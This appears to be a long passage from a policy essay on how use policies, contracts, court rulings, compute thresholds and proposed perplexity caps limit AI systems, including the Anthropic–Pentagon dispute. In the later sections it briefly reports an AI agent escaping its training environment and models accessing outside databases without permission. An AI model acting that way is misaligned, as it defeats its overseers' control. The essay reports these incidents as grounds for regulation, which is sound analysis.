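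Like the destruction of DNA samples, these orders prevent even unforeseen uses. They also take away what the company gained, whereas a fine may be less than the model is worth. But the FTC first has to show that a company broke the law, as Everalbum did by misleading its customers. A company that disclosed the same reuse in its terms might not have deceived anyone, even if few customers read them, but a purpose limitation rule could still apply.

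The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion says that regulators may also order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully, if that is proportionate. Proportionality will matter most for widely used models. Police kept using the British DNA database while officials deleted innocent people's profiles from it, but deleting a model takes it away from every user. A regulator can much more easily order the deletion of a photo app's face recognition software than of a model on which hospitals, schools and thousands of businesses depend.

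## 2024 to today: company use policies and government customers

AI developers also write their own purpose limits. Most publish an acceptable-use policy, which lists things customers agree not to do with a model, such as writing malware or harassing someone. These policies cover general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act does not confine to one purpose. A company can adopt a policy without waiting for a legislature, and can usually drop it just as easily.

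### How an acceptable-use policy works

A customer accepts the policy as part of a contract. If a debt collector uses a chatbot to write threatening letters, the developer can suspend the collector's account or sue for breach. The people who receive the letters usually cannot enforce the policy, because they are not parties to the contract. The developer can act only if it notices the breach, which is easier when the model runs on the developer's own computers.

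AI companies can find it much harder to monitor government customers than commercial ones. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the federal judge Rita Lin described the difference at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic trains its commercial models to behave well, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and has customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies, the monitoring software cannot block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the requests nor the risk scores the software gives them. Lin called the policy for military work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would probably find out that an agency had broken the policy only if somebody told the company.

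A developer can normally change its use policy for ordinary customers by posting a new version, and it can revise its promises about when to pause development in much the same way. A large customer may negotiate its own terms, which then change only if both sides agree, but a customer that size can also press for looser terms.

### Two bans that companies dropped

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI listed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among its prohibited uses. It then removed "military and warfare" without announcing the change, as The Intercept (2024) reported two days later. It kept the ban on developing weapons. A spokesperson said the company was trying to make the policy clearer and easier to read, according to The Decoder.

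OpenAI gave a fuller reason in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024). The company said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure widely used software, and that it was unclear whether a ban on "military" uses prohibited this work. It said customers still could not use its tools to harm people or for "communications surveillance".

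The old wording was broad enough to prohibit harmless work, such as a payroll system for an army hospital. OpenAI could have fixed that with an exception for cybersecurity or administration. Deleting the phrase also allowed work that is neither harmless nor weapons development, such as helping to plan a military operation.

Google went further a year later, on 4 February 2025, when it dropped its list of AI applications it would "not pursue". It had published the list in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Quartz reported that Google now promised "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*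 (2025) described the change as backtracking.

According to the Jersey Evening Post (2025), Google executives explained that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies sharing democratic values should help governments with national security. That is a serious argument for selling AI to a democratic country's armed forces, but a weaker one for dropping the surveillance pledge, which had only ruled out surveillance that broke international norms. The change also made Google's conduct harder to check, because an outsider could see whether Google was building a weapon, but Google itself decides what oversight is "appropriate".

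### Why the terms may be hard to enforce

Even if a company keeps its use policy, a court might not enforce it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that AI companies might not own what they place conditions on.

A copyright licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. But copyright does not cover most model outputs, and most developers claim no ownership of them. It may not cover the parameters either, because a court could see them as purely functional, like a procedure. If nobody owns copyright in the parameters, a person who downloads them may not need a licence, and the licence's conditions lose much of their legal force.

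The developer can fall back on ordinary contract law, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it doesn't cover a stranger who copies model output that a customer posted online. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy. Henderson and Lemley think the federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks would offer developers only limited help.

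They found that developers had suspended some accounts but that none had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of these terms. No developer sued the people who used openly available image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, even though almost all the licences prohibited this. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that offered such pictures.

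The argument is strongest for models that anyone can download. It matters less for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can close an account without holding a copyright. It is also weaker for a negotiated contract with a government department, because both sides have agreed to the terms and a term against surveillance doesn't restrict copying. Such a contract can still be hard to enforce in practice. The developer may never learn of a breach, and a company that sues the United States over a contract can generally win money but not an order to stop the breach.

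Henderson and Lemley do not regret all of this, because restrictive terms can discourage honest research and shut out competitors. They would rather have "statutory provisions, not private fiat" separate good uses of AI from bad ones. California's AI Transparency Act combines the two. It makes developers require, in their licences, that customers keep a hidden label on AI-generated content. A developer that learns a customer has disabled the label must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A licence with no copyright behind it might be worthless, but the Act itself also requires the customer to stop using the system.

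### Anthropic's two restrictions

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, treated such terms as real constraints and tried very hard to remove two of them from its dealings with Anthropic.

Anthropic had already loosened its policy for the department, and by January 2026 it allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", where the second broadly means attacks in which no person decides to kill. With both restrictions in place, the department had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, had signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

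That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

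Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

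Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes.

The department drew its reasons mainly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says press reports linked that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not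 object to that use. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress had assigned cases under the newer statute to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. The final rulings came a month apart.

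| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 defence procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
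| Result | Designation set aside, wider bans blocked | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition, but Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question under the 2018 Act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The judges also viewed Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the department tests each new version before using it. Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the department could not rely on old ones "trapped in amber". Both points are right, since Anthropic could not switch Claude off during a battle but could train the next version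 to refuse more requests. Something similar had happened by accident in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Testing should catch the more obvious refusals before an operation, though perhaps not the rare ones.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to involve deception, because it appears in the Act beside words like "sabotage", whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

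Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)), but the designation under the 2018 Act still keeps Claude out of military contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

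### Who should set the limits

The judges disagreed about whether the government could go beyond changing suppliers and designate Anthropic a security risk. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Neither court had to decide whether a company should restrict what a government does with AI.

The government's best argument is that military policy should be under democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a military practice or refuse to pay for it, but nobody elected Amodei. His two restrictions may seem reasonable, but another chief executive might withhold a model from a war he opposed, or from the defence of a country he disliked. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

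Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to phone the company for permission to make an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) wrote that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

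Anthropic's best argument is that the law was written for weaker technology. Amodei told the department that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. They could do less with the records when an analyst had to read them. An AI system could combine them into a file on almost everyone, and each purchase would be as lawful as before, which makes this a case of capability drift, as with phone data in Sweden.

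The case for the other restriction was a more ordinary one about product safety. Anthropic thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, and a manufacturer may decline to sell a product for a job it considers unsafe. As models improve, this argument weakens and the argument for restricting surveillance gets stronger.

The government is right that a company is poorly suited to make these decisions permanently. But it assumes that elected representatives had already made them, when they mostly had not done so for AI surveillance.

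### What "any lawful use" leaves out

The crime-prevention purpose of the British DNA database is broad, but it excludes insurers and employers. "Any lawful use" is broader still, and it adds almost nothing as a purpose limit because it excludes only what is forbidden by other laws, which the department had to obey anyway.

If Congress banned a particular kind of surveillance, the clause would automatically exclude it from every contract. The clause is therefore reasonable where Congress has legislated, but it offers weak protection elsewhere. When the dispute began, no federal statute banned autonomous weapons outright. The department's main rule was a 2023 directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a secretary can rewrite that directive without a vote.

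Unlike Anthropic's refusal, a statute would bind the department whichever company it bought from. Within hours of the department saying it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. OpenAI and the department said the deal included safeguards, but Amodei called them "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Whether or not he was right, the department could get a capable model without settling its dispute with Anthropic.

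Congress could also give inspectors access to records that a supplier never sees, and set penalties for officials who break the rules. Without a public vote, the parties can agree to contracts like Anthropic's, or to forms like those Orange County's prosecutors used to build their DNA database. A statute's wording would still matter a great deal, as Anthropic found when the same refusal produced opposite results under the 2010 and 2018 laws.

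Congress has come close to closing the gap in surveillance law at least once. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. It would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The bill did not mention AI, but it would have cut off much of the data for the kind of surveillance Anthropic feared. The Senate never voted on it. A narrower bill from 2023 would have barred federal spending on any system that let AI launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Bills still pending when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will also lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the Congress elected in November 2026.

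## 2022 to today: laws and proposals that limit what AI systems can do

Anthropic's contract terms limited how the Pentagon could use Claude but did not limit Claude's abilities. Abilities are harder to limit because developers do not fully choose them. A laboratory decides which loci to measure, and the DNA profile contains only the results at those loci. An AI developer chooses the data and the training method but has to test the trained model to find out what it can do.

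Those tests find only the abilities that somebody thinks to look for. The abilities also keep changing, because a developer can train the model further and a customer can connect it to a web browser or let it run code. A test can also badly underestimate a model because of how the request is worded. In 2022 Google researchers raised the share of school maths problems that their PaLM model solved from 18% to 57%, without changing the model, by putting examples in the prompt with the reasoning written out.

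Further training can have a similar effect. Companies first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection (pretraining). They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving a problem or writing code that works. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives figures that separate the two stages. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests.

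The gap was wider between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Testers used different settings for different models, which may explain a gap of three points but is much less likely to explain one of 22.

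### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer that significantly alters a device normally has to apply to the FDA again, which is impractical for software that improves whenever its maker retrains it. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the agency published final guidance on plans for AI two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

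Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its approved plan lets it retrain the software on images from more hospitals if each new version passes a test on 1,000 X-rays that the company never uses for training. Of these, 200 show a collapsed lung. To pass, the software must flag at least 180 of those 200 and no more than 80 of the other 800.

- Version 2 finds 188 and wrongly flags 72. The company can release it.
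- Version 3 finds 190 but wrongly flags 96. It is better at finding collapsed lungs, but the company cannot release it under the plan.
- Version 4 passes, and the engineers notice that it can also pick out early lung cancer. Advertising it for that would change the device's intended use, so the company has to apply again.

Version 4 is a case of capability drift, and the plan deals with it sensibly. The company has permission only for the changes on its list, so nobody had to predict that the software would learn to spot cancer.

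The method depends on conditions that general-purpose models rarely meet. The FDA can set a pass mark for software that detects collapsed lungs because an X-ray either shows one or does not, and the agency can keep the software off the market until it is satisfied. A chatbot's developer could not list every task the next version might do better, and in most countries chatbots do not need a regulator's approval before release. The plan would suit a product built on a general-purpose model for one medical task, though its maker would need to know when the underlying model changes.

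### Thresholds that trigger duties

Legislators who want to regulate general-purpose models have mostly used a measure that developers can estimate before training, the number of calculations it takes. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

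6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

That model would be over the threshold in the EU's AI Act but under the one in California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

| Law | Threshold | Who else it covers or leaves out | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | The European Commission can add smaller models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
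| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The fullest duties apply only to developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Applies to large developers, much as in California | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours |

None of these laws caps what a model can do. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, without prescribing any standard. New York came closer to a cap with the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor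 Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the prohibition was dropped. The Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

There is a decent argument for starting with disclosure. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence legislators lack. If its threshold only decides who has to publish documents, setting it slightly wrong does limited damage. California now seems to want more than documents. In November 2026, the Governor announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).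 A badly placed threshold would matter more if it decided which models had to meet those standards.

### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, and "considerably less" in many cases. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. The count includes reinforcement learning, as SB 53's does, so different ways of counting do not explain the low totals.

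Anthropic could still fall under the California law. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold, and one commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new "frontier model", as the National Law Review explains. A record-setting Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not qualify, so California law would not require a report, though Anthropic could publish one voluntarily. The same would be true in New York. In the EU, the model would be at five times the threshold, and the Commission could designate a capable model even below it.

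The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised SB 53 but warned that its fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations could stop tracking capability. It estimated that training efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take a quarter as many in 32 months and fall below the threshold, while older, less efficient models stayed above it. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) had raised the opposite concern, "scope creep", as cheaper computing carried more developers over the threshold. Both could happen at once, in which case the law would cover more companies while missing some of the most capable models.

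Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the department's *transparency in frontier ai act* page. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would still have to vote on them. Lowering the training compute threshold to 10^25 operations would bring most of the missing models back, along with some unremarkable ones. California could instead require a report on every major model from a large frontier developer, however it was trained, so that the duty would not depend on the size of one training run.

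Model registries could help regulators track abilities that appear after a model's release. McKernon and colleagues proposed that developers check their entries twice a year and update them with any changes. Regulators would then have more recent information than tests from the week of release, though the updates would not stop a model from gaining an ability.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

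The idea of an actual cap has come from AI companies themselves. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. This average is called log-perplexity or loss, and lower is better.

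The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical probability given to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
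| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Somewhere between scores of 40% and 47%, a seemingly small difference, OpenAI's models went from struggling with much of mathematics to producing new results in it. Nobody could have inferred this from the score, and Pachocki wrote of the next range, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be". He proposed that developers agree on a score they will not pass until a concrete milestone shows that people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

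On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

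Those details are urgent if the recent trend continues. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, which would leave little time to negotiate an industry agreement.

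### Objections to a perplexity limit

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but doubted that this one should set the limit. The measure doesn't include what a model learns through reinforcement learning, so it would hardly reflect the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3. Developers could respond to a cap on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

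Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worried that companies could also game the measure. In an extreme case, a company could train an excellent model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite and would satisfy any limit. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

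Comparing companies is also awkward because their models divide text differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in four. If the first treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its loss per token is 0.69, even though both models predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple cap would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to dislike the measure, but Larsen and colleagues, who have no model to sell, share several of its concerns. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of the problem with comparing companies.

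A cap on models also does not stop research. Companies would keep finding better training methods that they were not allowed to use fully. If the cap were lifted, or someone broke it or stole the methods, AI abilities could jump quickly. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would prefer to limit the research as well. They still support the cap, because even a temporary delay gives people more time for safety work, and because companies could improve a crude standard once they had one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks perplexity is at least a much better measure than compute alone, since so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

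Anthropic would rather combine several measures than use a single score. These would cover what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI is doing. The combination would be harder to game, but it would leave more room for argument about whether a company had reached the limit. The main attraction of a single score is that it leaves less room for such argument. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

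### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it not to train models beyond certain levels of danger until it had suitable safeguards, even if competitors carried on. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic to regular public reports on risk. It also mentions delaying development if Anthropic believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

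Kaplan told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that tests were too uncertain to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company could not put some of the safeguards in place without government help.

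Chris Painter, METR's policy director, accepted that there were reasons for the change but worried about its effect. A fixed threshold can act as an alarm that forces a decision. Without one, danger may rise gradually, with no moment when anyone feels obliged to stop. A simpler criticism is that the commitment was only worth having if it held when competitors were moving fast. Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the commitment, then gave it up when keeping it looked like a disadvantage.

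The argument about competition is still serious, and it supports a statute or agreement that binds everyone. Companies can pause for a while without one. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. A commenter on the LessWrong post mentions a large training run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. But each company made its own decision to stop and can resume when it chooses.

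### Should the law limit abilities at all?

Many people think legislators should regulate what people do with AI and not what it is able to do. Newsom took a version of this view in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier California bill that would have imposed much stricter duties on the largest models. He objected that the bill set its duties by a model's size and cost rather than by whether it was used in a risky setting, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Kaplan's figures have made the second objection look stronger.

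A cap on an ability also cannot separate its good uses from its bad ones. A model that finds flaws in software helps a company that wants to fix them as much as a thief who wants to exploit them. Limiting general ability to stop the thief would also slow work in medicine and mathematics. A rule on use can punish the theft, and regulators can write it without knowing how the next model will perform.

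The reply is that some abilities can do harm before anyone deploys the model, or when people ignore the rules on its use. OpenAI's agent escaped during training, when there was no customer whose use a law could have restricted. GovAI's report mentions models that have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. If someone steals a model's parameters or a developer publishes them, a use policy restrains only the people who choose to follow it. Police can destroy a DNA sample and keep a usable profile, but a developer cannot remove a model's dangerous abilities as cleanly, because they are spread through the same parameters as its other abilities.

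This justifies rules that apply before release, though not necessarily a cap on general intelligence. A legislature could require a developer to secure its training environment and test for a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before training a larger model. That would have addressed the escape more directly than a perplexity score. The case for a general cap is stronger if dangerous abilities appear together and without warning, as Pachocki expects, because then nobody would know which tests to run.

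Enforcing any cap internationally would be difficult. Several proposed agreements rely on governments monitoring the large computing centres that advanced training requires. If powerful models need much less computing than people thought, as backslashN fears, a secret project could use a centre too small for anyone to monitor. One commenter replied that the most dangerous models may still need a lot of computing. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so reproducing it would still take about 10^26. Further improvements in training methods would lower that figure.
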